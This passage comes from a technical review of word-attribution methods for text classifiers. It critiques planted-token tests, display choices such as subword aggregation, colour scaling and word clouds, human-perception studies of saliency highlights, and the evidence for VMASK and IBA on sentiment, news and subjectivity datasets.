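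In a separate experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off or strengthened them and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) far more than with these effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. However, the methods were used to explain the simple classifier, not GPT-2's preference, so they may have been more faithful to the classifier than this comparison suggests. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task.

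### Whether planted tokens are too simple

Natural evidence is rarely as clear as a planted token, which decides the label alone, has no synonyms in the text, and cannot be outweighed by other words. In an ordinary review, several words of praise may repeat each other while a complaint supports the opposite label. A method that finds the planted token "#0" every time might therefore still handle words like "superb" and "wonderful" badly.

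The results of Bastings and colleagues support the objection, since precision often fell sharply when the rule involved two tokens instead of one. A high score with planted tokens is therefore best seen as a minimum requirement. A low score is more informative, because if a method misses a token that alone determines the label, it is unlikely to be reliable with subtler evidence. This inference isn't certain, though, because the classifier learned the invented token's embedding only from the planted texts, and methods that multiply by the embedding might handle that token differently from a common word.

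More natural tests provide less certainty. The articles in the beer reviews are ordinary words, but the labels are random, so there is no real task to learn. Hybrid documents contain natural evidence, but nobody knows exactly which words carry it. Zhou and colleagues suggest using language models to generate more realistic planted features in future work.

Testing with planted tokens suits someone looking for shortcuts that are almost as simple, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup data or numerical ratings in film reviews. It is weaker evidence of whether a method correctly ranks the praise in an ordinary review. It also can't cover shortcuts that no highlight could show, such as a classifier's reliance on the overlap between two sentences.

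Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real classifier. This means training a classifier that must use known features and checking that the planned method highlights them. Since the best method changes with the network, the dataset and the rule, the dry run should use the same kind of network and similar texts, with the method's settings unchanged. For a BERT-sized classifier, this takes little more computation than an extra training run, and repeating it a few times with different random starts would show whether the result was luck.

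## Showing word scores to a reader

An attribution method that finds the right words in testing can still mislead readers, because someone has to decide how to display its scores. Choices that look like formatting can change which word seems most important.

### Joining the pieces of a word

BERT might split "heartwarming" into "heart" and "##warming", where the hash signs mark a continuation. Suppose an attribution method gives these pieces 0.20 and 0.30, and gives "great" 0.35. The ranking then depends on how we join the pieces:

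| Rule | "heartwarming" | "great" | Higher-ranked word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.35 | heartwarming |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | great |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.35 | great |

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the scores of a word's pieces, *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, and *Learning to Explain* (2026), which is unrelated to the L2X method, takes the maximum.

Summing makes sense for methods whose scores add up to a meaningful total, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. The three pieces above add up to 0.85. Summing keeps that total across the two words, but averaging reduces it to 0.60, so the display leaves out part of the prediction.

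Summing scores that can't be negative favours words with many pieces. In IBA, even a token with average activations can get a high score, so a word split into three pieces, such as "ailments" in *More Than Words*, could outrank a one-piece word without contributing to the prediction. Averaging seems safer for such scores. Taking the maximum causes a different problem when scores have signs. If a word's pieces scored −0.40 and 0.05, the maximum would be 0.05, and a word that counted against the label would appear to support it weakly.

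Methods that delete or replace parts of the text can alter a whole word at once, which avoids having to choose how to combine the scores of its pieces. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared the two approaches on spoken words and found that altering whole words gave much more reliable scores than combining the scores of smaller pieces afterwards. Sound recordings have far more pieces per word than text does, so the gain for text is probably smaller.

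### Sign, scale and cut-off

If a display uses the same colour for positive and negative scores, "dreadful" in a mixed but positive review looks like a reason for the positive label. Two colours solve this, provided the display also names the label, because the scores depend on which label is being explained. *DePass* (2025) scores the words of "The capital of France is" once for the continuation "Paris" and once for "known", and the scores differ. A news story with four possible topics likewise has four sets of scores, one for each topic.

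The sign also matters when we combine local scores into a global one. Suppose "not" scores 0.40 in one review and −0.40 in another. The signed average is zero, which makes the word look irrelevant. *TopEx* (2023) combines absolute values instead, which would give 0.40 but would not show that the word pushes the two predictions in opposite directions. Printing both numbers would show this and take little space.

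Colours need a scale, and many displays give the darkest shade to the highest score in each text. The first word of text A below has ten times the score of the first word of text B, but the two texts look identical on that scale:

| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, raw scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Text B, raw scores | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Text A, divided by its own maximum | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
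| Text B, divided by its own maximum | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Text A, divided by 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Text B, divided by 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the scores are changes in probability, the first word moved the prediction by 90 percentage points in text A and by 9 in text B. A reader of the usual display would think that one word decided each classification.

Scaling all scores by the largest in the dataset keeps this difference visible. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) scaled their colours this way in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, dividing every score by 0.405, the largest in their data. But a single extreme score makes everything else pale. One could give the darkest shade to every score above, say, the 99th percentile, and state this in the legend. An even simpler option is to print the raw scores next to the scaled ones, as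 *DePass* does. For IBA, whose scores are hard to compare between texts, scaling each text separately is more defensible, but then the display should include a note that shades in different texts don't correspond.

A cut-off determines which words are highlighted, based on their scores. Chen and Ji colour the top three words in each of their two opening examples, which is half of each six-word sentence. In a 268-word film review, the same rule would mark about 1% of the text. *More Than Words* compares highlighted words with highlighted sentences and limits both to 10% of the text. This limit adapts to length, but it allows less than one word in a six-word sentence.

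Highlighting a fixed number of words also hides near-ties. If the limit is three and four words score 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, the fourth gets no colour and looks as irrelevant as "of". A text in which no word matters much still gets three highlights. Still, one argument for marking few words is a study by Joshi and Vogel, cited in *DxHF* (2025), in which limiting the number of highlighted words helped people read.

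### Highlights, bars, clouds and plots

| Display | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | Each word in its sentence | Exact scores, and how the word behaves in other texts |
| Bar chart | Scores that readers can compare on one axis | The sentence, if the bars are sorted by score |
| Word cloud | Which words score highly across a dataset | Sentences, counts and usually the label |
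| Plot of score against frequency | Whether the high scores belong to rare words | Sentences, and the names of words where points overlap |

Highlighted text is usually the best choice for a single prediction, because the reader can see whether "good" follows "not". But it still colours the two words separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes displays that score pairs of words or pairs of phrases instead. A pair display could show that "not" and "good" matter together, but a 268-word review contains 35,778 pairs of words, so the display would have to leave out nearly all of them.

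Word clouds are common for global scores, and Chen and Ji use them for VMASK. They are compact and appealing, but a poor basis for judging whether words belong to a task. A word found in three texts appears the same size as a word found in three thousand if their scores are equal. Many readers will also assume that size means frequency, as it does in most word clouds. At the same font size, "exceedingly" covers several times the area of "bad", so long words get extra prominence unrelated to their scores.

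The method for combining local scores matters even more. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) notes that adding up the scores from every occurrence favours frequent words, because a word like "the" adds a little noise each time. If "the" scored 0.01 in 10,000 places, its total would be 100, while "superb" with 0.40 in 200 places would total only 80. Averaging would rank "superb" far above "the", but a word that occurs once and happens to score 0.60 would rank above both. *TopEx* has an adjustable weight that can either keep or remove the effect of frequency.

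A plot with frequency on one axis and average score on the other makes this problem visible. Words in the corner for high scores and low counts need checking before anyone draws a conclusion from them. One then has to look up the sentences separately, so for a few dozen words a plain table is more useful. These three rows are invented to show the format:

| Word | Average score | Reviews containing it | Label it supports | Example |
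|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.42 | 310 (285 positive, 25 negative) | positive | "A superb cast rescues a slow first hour." |
| plot | 0.12 | 1,240 (496 positive, 744 negative) | negative | "The plot collapses once they leave the island." |
| Marlowe | 0.39 | 4 (4 positive, 0 negative) | positive | "Marlowe plays the older brother." |

In a word cloud, "Marlowe" would be nearly as large as "superb". The table shows that the score for "Marlowe" comes from four reviews, too few to establish an association with the label, and that the example contains no praise. "Plot" would be tiny in the cloud or missing from it, though its count shows a clear association with negative reviews.

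The example sentence should be chosen at random, because the most striking sentence would often make the word seem more sensible than it is. Another column could give the average fall in the prediction when the word is deleted, since nothing else in the table tests whether the classifier used the word.

### What people take from coloured words

People can misunderstand a display of word scores even when it is accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

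The shades were in fact random, so they had no connection with a word's length or meaning. If long words get higher ratings than short ones with the same shade, the difference must come from the readers. Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each property of the word and sentence, and accounts for some people giving higher ratings in general.

The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did use the display roughly as intended. But other properties also changed the ratings. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and again in English with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients:

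| Property that changed the ratings | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | yes | yes | yes |
| Length of the sentence | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the shade within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| How positive or negative the word is | yes | not tested | no |
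| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |

Word length was the only factor that affected ratings in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, while in German they levelled off at around 15 letters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer word has a larger coloured area, which explains why ratings rose but not why they then fell.

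The effect of rank shows that people judged a shade partly by comparing it with the other shades in the sentence. Scaling the shades to each text's own maximum probably encourages this, because shades can't then be compared between texts.

In the first study, participants gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than neutral words with the same shade. They seem to have combined what the display showed with their own judgment of which words matter. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. If people discount highlights that surprise them, they will tend to overlook a classifier's shortcuts, which developers most need to find. However, the effect did not reappear with integrated gradients, so it may be smaller or less general than the participant's comment suggests.

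It is harder to say how large these distortions are. The curves for word length have no single size, but some of the other estimates can be converted into steps on the seven-point scale. The statistical model places each rating on a continuous scale and estimates the points where one rating changes to the next. In the German study these points are 1.73 apart on average, so an estimate of 1.73 is worth about one step:

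| German study | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals instead of lower case | 1.91 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| First letter capital instead of lower case | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Word used as a number, compared with punctuation | 1.39 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

A fifth of a step is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a classifier. A whole step might, but the estimate for capitals is very uncertain.

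### The influence of neighbouring words

In a 2023 study, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the shade of one word changes how important the word beside it seems to people, such as whether "York" seems more important than its own shade indicates when "New" is dark. They used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that the model was checking facts. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random shades and from 36 who saw SHAP scores for a real model.

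When the shades were random, a darker word on the left made a moderately shaded word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If they didn't, a darker neighbour on either side made the word seem less important, presumably by contrast.

The evidence for these neighbour effects is weaker than for word length. With random shades, the p-value was below 0.0001 for word length, 0.002 for unrelated left neighbours, 0.038 for left neighbours in a phrase and 0.049 for unrelated right neighbours. With SHAP scores, the significant neighbour effect came from right neighbours in a phrase, which had shown no effect with random shades. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP scores of adjacent words are related. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. It seems safe to say that neighbours can influence readers, but not to predict in which direction.

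Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof that such effects exist. They did not test a remedy, but they question whether displays should keep scoring single words. Colouring "New York" as one unit would at least remove the question of how much importance passes from "New" to "York", but someone would have to decide where each phrase begins and ends.

### Two attempts at correction

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study: adjusted shading and bars. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with adjusted shading and 50 with bars.

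The adjusted shading uses the statistical model from the first study to predict how important a word will seem. If $u(s,x)$ is the predicted impression from a shade $s$ on a word with properties $x$, the bias is

$$b=u(s',x)-u(s,x_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $s$ is the original shade, $s'$ the adjusted one and $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference word. A positive $b$ means that the word will seem too important, so the procedure makes it paler. A negative $b$ makes it darker. The procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly, because changing one shade alters the ranks of the others. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", it faded "thanks" and darkened everything else.

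According to the model's own predictions, adjusting the shades removed 84% to 100% of the bias in three short examples. With real readers, the adjusted shades removed the tendency for ratings to drift as people saw more sentences, but replaced the effect of word length with a different one that Schuff and colleagues consider equally distorting. The adjustment also raised ratings overall by about 0.7 of a step. Adjusted shades no longer correspond to the scores, so a reader who consults a legend will get the wrong number.

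The bar chart is simpler and worked better against the effect of word length. Each word got a bar in an equal space above the text, and the effect practically disappeared, which supports the explanation that the coloured area had caused it. Ratings were about 0.4 of a step lower than with shading, which is neither better nor worse because there is no correct rating. Neither remedy helped with most of the other distortions. People still judged scores relative to each other when they saw bars, although Schuff and colleagues had expected a bar's visible zero and maximum to prevent this.

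### What readers prefer

Bars may be easier to read correctly, but people don't seem to like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each classify 200 research articles by study type. The abstracts showed a model's attention weights as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word, and the experts rated how helpful the marked words were from 1 to 5. Bars averaged 1.57 to 1.75, depending on the type of article. Where the difference from bars was significant, background colour averaged 2.09 to 2.58 and text brightness 2.03 to 2.34.

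These low ratings could mean that attention weights pick unhelpful words, that the experts needed no help, or both. The same experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4 on average, whichever display they saw. Printing the probability next to the highlights is therefore an easy improvement, and would also help readers notice when a strongly coloured text has an uncertain label.

Background colour also had the lowest score for mental demand, at 37 out of 100, compared with 46 for plain text and 49 for bars. But the standard deviations were about 25 points and only five experts took part, so the ranking could easily change with other participants, however many ratings each expert gave.

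Helpfulness ratings also don't measure whether people read the scores correctly. Schuff and colleagues found an advantage for bars when they measured how people interpreted the scores, whereas Carvallo and colleagues found a disadvantage when they asked for people's opinions. The studies also placed the bars differently, one in a separate chart and the other directly under the words. For a developer checking a classifier, reading the scores correctly surely matters more than finding the display helpful. A table of scores beside the coloured text would make the display less dependent on how people interpret colours or bars.

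Other designers replace the highlights. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared highlighted words with written explanations for a classifier that detects fake reviews. They had first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake, then instructed a language model to write explanations using the cues those people mentioned, such as experiential detail and coherence. In a study with 166 participants, the written explanations did better than the highlights on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

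Fake reviews are hard to explain with highlighted words because real and fake reviews use much the same words. Naveed and colleagues regard word scores as useful where particular words distinguish the labels, as in sentiment classification, and they don't claim that written explanations are better in general. These written explanations may be plausible without being faithful, whereas a highlight on a meaningless word gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

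## What the comparisons on news, sentiment and subjectivity data show

Chen and Ji conclude that VMASK selects words that match the task, while IBA selects some that don't. They compared the methods on seven datasets. Judging which words match a task requires knowing what the labels in its dataset mean.

### Where the labels came from

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length in words | Test texts |
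|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews | positive, negative | 268 | 25,000 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | positive, negative | 138 | 38,000 |
| AG News | Short news stories | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | 32 | 7,600 |
| Subj | Sentences about films | subjective, objective | 23 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Film review sentences | positive, negative | 19 | 1,821 |
| SST-1 | Film review sentences | five grades of sentiment | 18 | 2,210 |
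| TREC | Questions | six types of answer | 10 | 500 |

The IMDB and Yelp labels come from the star ratings reviewers gave. Some reviewers also write the rating in the review, so the text contains the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) shows a negative IMDB review that includes "Rating: 4/10". An attribution method called HTA gave its highest score in this review to "10", while LIME's top word for what seems to be the same review was "vampire". A reader would accept "4/10" as evidence, but "10" alone looks odd because it would also appear in "9/10". The classifier may well have used the two numbers together. "Vampire" could be an error by LIME or a real association between vampire films and bad reviews. Counting how often the word appears in negative and positive reviews would help to tell which.

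The AG News labels seem to be the categories that the stories already had in a large news collection, so nobody had to find evidence for a topic in each story. The texts also contain words that identify their sources, such as "reuters" near the start of a story. These words could be associated with the business topic if most of an agency's stories in the collection are about business.

*FrenchNews-7* (2026) checked for such traces in a classifier that assigns French articles to editorial desks. It masked bylines, section headers and publishers' names in 199 articles, and no category's F1 changed. But the search found only four such tokens in all the articles, so these explicit labels were rare, and the result does not show that the classifier did not use each publisher's style.

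Subj is the easiest dataset to misunderstand. Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, built it to train a program that removes plot description from film reviews, so that a second program can judge their sentiment more accurately. They labelled the text automatically by source. All 5,000 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, such as "bold, imaginative, and impossible to resist", counted as subjective, and all 5,000 sentences from Internet Movie Database plot summaries counted as objective, though they describe the plot sentences as only "(mostly) objective".

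The label therefore records where a sentence came from. Words for what characters do, such as "murders" or "marries", should go with "objective", because plot summaries usually describe a film's events. "Film" probably goes with "subjective", because reviewers discuss the film itself. Few readers would accept these words as evidence of subjectivity or objectivity unless they knew how the dataset was made.

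Single words also seem to carry most of the information in Subj. Pang and Lee gave a simple Naive Bayes classifier only the list of words in each sentence, and it was right 92% of the time. Chen and Ji's ordinary LSTM reached 90.2% and their ordinary BERT 95.1%, though on a different split of the data.

The source of a sentence is still of some use as a guide to its subjectivity. Pang and Lee applied their program to full film reviews and classified each review's sentiment from part of its text. Accuracy was 86.4% with the sentences that the program labelled subjective and 71% with those it labelled objective. The program had evidently learned to find opinions. But film reviews mix opinion with plot, as Subj does, so this result doesn't show that words about marriage would indicate objectivity in a restaurant review.

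### Small gains in accuracy

Chen and Ji trained a CNN, an LSTM and a BERT model on each of the seven datasets. VMASK gave higher accuracy than any other training method in all 21 combinations. Its gain over the ordinary classifier averaged 0.8 percentage points and ranged from 0.01 (BERT on SST-2) to 2.6 (the CNN on SST-1).

Winning 21 times out of 21 is unlikely to be luck, but many of the gains are tiny. BERT's gain on TREC is only three questions. Chen and Ji tuned each model's settings by hand and do not report how much results varied across training runs, so extra care with their own method could have produced some of the advantage. BERT with VMASK also had a head start because, according to the instructions for Chen and Ji's *VMASK* code, it uses word embeddings from a BERT model already trained on the task.

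Later papers make the gains look smaller. In 2022, Ge and colleagues ran VMASK from its public code. Sekhon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer*, a paper that lists both Chen and Ji among its authors, also compare it with ordinary BERT:

| Accuracy of BERT (%) | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original results (2020), ordinary | 91.80 | 96.42 | 93.59 | 95.10 |
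| Original results (2020), VMASK | 93.04 | 96.80 | 94.24 | 96.40 |
| Re-run from public code (2022), ordinary | 91.75 | 96.30 | 93.09 | 96.40 |
| Re-run from public code (2022), VMASK | 92.06 | 96.30 | 93.52 | 96.68 |
| Follow-up paper (2023), ordinary | 91.88 | not tested | 92.05 | 96.40 |
| Follow-up paper (2023), VMASK | 93.04 | not tested | 94.24 | 96.40 |

On five of the six shared datasets, the accuracies Sekhon and colleagues reported in 2023 for BERT with VMASK match Chen and Ji's 2020 results to two decimals, so Sekhon and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures. Their figures for ordinary BERT are different. On Subj, they show ordinary BERT doing as well as BERT with VMASK, whereas Chen and Ji reported a gain of 1.3 points from VMASK. On AG News, the two papers' results for ordinary BERT differ by 1.5 points, more than twice the gain Chen and Ji reported there.

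In the re-run, VMASK was still slightly more accurate than ordinary BERT on most of the original tasks, but it was less accurate on three tasks that Chen and Ji had not tried. VMASK scored 85.0% against BERT's 87.1% for judging whether a sentence answers a question, 86.0% against 90.2% for recognising when two questions have the same meaning, and 79.4% against 82.5% for recognising grammatical sentences. Ge and colleagues attribute this to VMASK's reliance on word embeddings alone. That explanation is plausible because a word with a fixed score can't become more important when it matches a word in the other sentence.

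### What the deletion scores compare

Chen and Ji computed the AOPC for up to five deleted words, chosen by LIME or by sampled Shapley values. The changes from the ordinary classifier to the one with VMASK were, in percentage points:

| | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, LIME | 14.47 → 14.74 | 10.69 → 11.38 | 5.66 → 9.03 | 9.77 → 12.40 |
| CNN, Shapley | 15.53 → 15.53 | 13.57 → 15.06 | 9.88 → 9.98 | 8.84 → 12.88 |
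| LSTM, LIME | 14.34 → 15.10 | 8.72 → 9.70 | 7.00 → 7.39 | 9.67 → 11.68 |
| LSTM, Shapley | 15.80 → 16.48 | 10.55 → 10.99 | 6.62 → 7.65 | 11.66 → 12.74 |
| BERT, LIME | 10.63 → 12.64 | 6.30 → 6.49 | 7.00 → 8.47 | 13.08 → 17.82 |
| BERT, Shapley | 12.97 → 13.18 | 18.06 → 18.17 | 7.21 → 10.02 | 33.22 → 34.22 |

VMASK scored higher in 39 of 42 comparisons across all seven datasets. It tied once and scored slightly lower twice, both times on TREC, where deleting five words removes half of an average question.

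These scores test the words chosen by LIME and by Shapley values, on classifiers trained with and without VMASK's mask, not the words that the mask itself favours. Chen and Ji accurately call this a classifier's interpretability to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't show that a display of the mask's values would highlight the right words. The two classifiers can also differ in AOPC for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations, and the scores have no random-deletion baseline.

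The choice of attribution method sometimes matters far more than the mask. For BERT on Subj, VMASK raises the LIME score from 13.08 to 17.82, but the Shapley score for ordinary BERT is already 33.22. LIME apparently missed many of the words that this classifier was sensitive to, with or without VMASK.

For the CNN on AG News, LIME's words score 5.66 without VMASK and 9.03 with it, while the Shapley words score just under 10 in both cases. Here VMASK hardly changed how far deleting well-chosen words could lower the probability, but it seems to have helped LIME find such words.

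One possible reason is that VMASK sets the embeddings of random words to zero during training. A classifier trained on incomplete texts might make more sensible predictions on the incomplete texts that LIME creates. This is an inference from the training procedure, and Chen and Ji did not test it.

The same practice could also directly raise or lower the AOPC. Hase and colleagues found that classifiers trained on texts with missing words usually had lower deletion scores, which would put VMASK at a disadvantage. But VMASK removes sentiment words less often than others, so the classifier can learn to depend on them, and deleting them could then cause a larger fall in the predicted probability. One could test this by training an ordinary classifier with random word removal at VMASK's average rate and comparing the scores again.

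### Two words out of 268

Post-hoc accuracy tests the mask's own values, because Chen and Ji used the global scores to choose the top $k$ words, for $k$ from 1 to 10. VMASK did better than IBA on all seven datasets. Given only the top two words, the CNN and the LSTM kept about 80% of their predictions, even on IMDB, where the average review has 268 words.

This is the paper's strongest result for VMASK. It uses words that occur in real test texts, and a mask that favoured useless words could hardly reach 80% accuracy with only two words, since guessing between two equally common labels would give 50%. A more demanding baseline would pick the two words by counting how often each word occurs with each label, but Chen and Ji don't include one.

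High post-hoc accuracy does not show whether a reader would accept the selected words. We would expect it from a mask that finds words associated with the label, including shortcuts. On Subj, a classifier given "murders" and "husband" could still predict "objective", and on the newsgroup posts, "Posting" and "Host" would probably have been enough for a prediction of "atheism".

The comparison with IBA may also be uneven. A text reduced to two words is closer to the training data of a classifier trained with zeroed words. The IBA classifiers were trained with noisy words instead, so their predictions may have changed because the input was unfamiliar, not because IBA ranked the words badly. This is also an inference. The difference in training would matter less if the test deleted the other words instead of zeroing them, since neither kind of classifier was trained on such short texts, but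 Chen and Ji don't specify which they did.

BERT with VMASK kept fewer of its predictions than the other two networks. Chen and Ji suggest that this is because BERT uses more context. The explanation is plausible, since two words taken out of a review have no context. It would also mean that a global word score describes BERT's decisions less well than those of the other networks.

### A different IBA

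For these experiments, Chen and Ji modified the IBA, which Schulz and colleagues designed as a post-hoc method. They started from its readout version, but applied the noise to the word embeddings, gave each word a single mask value, reduced the network that predicts the mask to one layer, and trained it together with the classifier.

These changes make sense for comparing two ways of training a classifier. But when the noise is added to the embeddings, IBA loses the advantage of scoring words in context, and a classifier trained alongside the mask can adapt to it.

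With IBA, accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary classifiers in most cases, but the LSTM's fell from 90.4% to 85.4% on TREC and the CNN's fell from 46.3% to 41.4% on SST-1. These drops suggest that the noise hid something useful. The weight on the information penalty, which strongly affects what IBA selects, might have been too high in these cases, but Chen and Ji don't report its value.

Even if VMASK beats this version of IBA, post-hoc IBA might select better words than VMASK's mask. One could test this by running post-hoc IBA on the classifier trained with VMASK and giving that classifier each method's top words.

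### Ten words in a cloud

Chen and Ji base their claim that IBA selects irrelevant words on word clouds, which show the ten highest-scored words for AG News with the CNN, Yelp with the LSTM and Subj with BERT. They find that VMASK selects words that fit the topic, such as "funnest" and "awsome" for sentiment and "encyclopedia" and "spaceport" for news, while IBA selects some irrelevant words, such as "undress" and "slurred".

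Each cloud shows only a tiny part of what a mask has learned. Its ten words are less than 0.05% of the vocabulary of either AG News (21,838 words) or Yelp (45,674 words). Each dataset appears with only one network, so readers can't tell whether a difference between clouds from two datasets comes from the texts or from the network.

With both methods, the highest scores are also likely to belong to rare words such as "awsome", which probably score highly because their embeddings are similar to those of more common words. The word clouds may therefore show more about how each network extrapolates than about how it treats the words that decide most predictions.

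Chen and Ji checked whether VMASK was simply selecting common words. The correlation between a word's frequency and its score was between −0.08 and 0.03 in every case. But this was a Pearson correlation, which measures how well the points fit a straight line. If they used raw word counts, a few extremely common words would dominate the result and could hide a preference for rare words.

"Undress" and "slurred" look strange beside "funnest", but whether they are irrelevant depends on the dataset, which Chen and Ji don't name when they criticise the two words. "Undress" would be a plausible sign of a plot summary in Subj, and so a good predictor of "objective". "Slurred" might describe a drunk waiter in a Yelp review. Both words would be hard to explain in AG News. Chen and Ji had no readers judge the words and give no counts, so the criticism rests on their own opinion, which they formed knowing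 which method was theirs.

The global LIME scores are better evidence that VMASK changes what a classifier relies on. Chen and Ji added up each word's LIME scores over 1,000 IMDB reviews. The top three words were:

| | Ordinary classifier | With VMASK |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | excellent, performances, brilliant | excellent, fine, favorite |
| LSTM | plot, excellent, liked | excellent, favorite, brilliant |
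| BERT | live, butcher, thrilling | powerful, thrilling, outstanding |

All nine words in the right-hand column express praise. They weren't selected by the mask, so it can't have produced this pattern just by scoring sentiment words highly. But three words per classifier is again very few, and some of the middle-column words that Chen and Ji call irrelevant are arguably relevant. Reviewers might mention "performances" more often when they admired the acting, and a film can "butcher" a novel.

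Word clouds for AG News can look much worse than this. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) presents them for classifiers that learn logical rules about which words are present. With one training method, the top word for Sci/Tech was "nasdaq", and "nasa" counted against the label. With two others, "nasa" was the top word and "nasdaq" scored 0.06 or less. The paper calls the results from these two methods correct, although a count might show that "nasdaq" is common in stories about technology companies.

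The first training method also gave "najaf" and "falluja", two Iraqi cities, high positive scores for Business, and gave "economy" a negative one. Yet the resulting classifier was only slightly less accurate than the others. A classifier that really treated "economy" as evidence against Business should make many more mistakes, so these scores may poorly summarize rules that involve several words.

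### Other researchers' verdict on VMASK

Ge and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about VMASK. They used LIME to pick the three most important words in three example sentences. For both ordinary BERT and BERT with VMASK, the picks included meaningless or irrelevant words such as "at", "of" and "out". For their own method, E-VarM, the picks included "olympics", "fun" and "stinging".

This doesn't prove that VMASK's classifier relies on "of", because LIME selected the words, and the criticism applies to ordinary BERT as well. The words also belong to the phrases "at times", "lots of fun" and "a sell out". Deleting "of" leaves "lots fun", which might change a classifier's prediction even if "of" has no effect by itself. The three examples were chosen to illustrate a new method's strengths, so as evidence they are about as weak as the word clouds.

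The two papers also disagree about what counts as relevant. Chen and Ji treat "plot" as an irrelevant word in film reviews. Ge and colleagues praise E-VarM for highlighting "characterisation" in the negative sentence "characterisation has been sacrificed for the sake of spectacle", because it is the subject of "sacrificed". Both words are neutral nouns for an aspect of a film. If "characterisation" is good evidence because of what the sentence says about it, "plot" could be too.

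The deletion scores cover more texts, 500 per dataset. The table gives the AOPC for BERT, with VMASK first and E-VarM second:

| Words deleted | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Subj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.38 / 4.25 | 1.15 / 1.61 | 2.34 / 3.08 | 2.31 / 1.94 |
| Up to 5 | 13.29 / 13.52 | 6.17 / 8.29 | 9.76 / 12.69 | 13.75 / 13.14 |
| Up to 9 | 19.89 / 20.47 | 9.55 / 12.61 | 15.60 / 19.63 | 22.97 / 23.32 |

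E-VarM did better than VMASK in 28 of 30 comparisons over ten datasets. The exceptions are Subj with one deletion and with five, and E-VarM is slightly ahead on Subj with nine. The differences on Subj are less than one point and could easily be noise. VMASK may do about as well there because single words carry most of the information, which would leave little for a mask that uses context to add.

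E-VarM might score higher on AOPC elsewhere because it uses context for its masks, because it also trains BERT on texts with some words removed, or both. The results don't separate these causes because Ge and colleagues report accuracy but not AOPC for a version without the extra training.

The re-run also provides a rough check on the original AOPC scores for BERT with VMASK, since both papers report results for deleting up to five words chosen by LIME. The scores are similar for IMDB, Yelp and AG News, but the re-run's are lower for Subj (13.75 instead of 17.82), SST-2 (33.5 instead of 46.9) and SST-1 (17.7 instead of 36.2). The Subj score is barely above the 13.08 that Chen and Ji found for ordinary BERT. A difference in the AOPC formula would probably have changed the scores for all the datasets, so it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Ge and colleagues don't give AOPC scores for ordinary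 BERT, so the re-run doesn't test whether VMASK raises them.

### IBA on film reviews and on news

Jiang and colleagues tested post-hoc IBA on finished BERT classifiers, which is closer to its intended use. They deleted the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell:

| | IMDB | AG News | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
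| Random | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.012 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.244 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.043 |
| IBA | 0.229 | 0.029 | 0.374 | 0.059 |

The MNLI column covers test texts from the same genres as the training texts, and results for other genres were similar. All the methods in each column explain the same classifier, so these comparisons avoid the main problem with the VMASK scores.

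On IMDB, the fall with IBA is two and a half times as large as with integrated gradients and about 20 times as large as with random deletions. On AG News, IBA comes last of the three attribution methods, but their results lie within 0.007 of each other, and without a measure of spread it is safer to call them a tie. Jiang and colleagues list document classification among the tasks on which IBA outperforms the other methods, but these figures don't support that.

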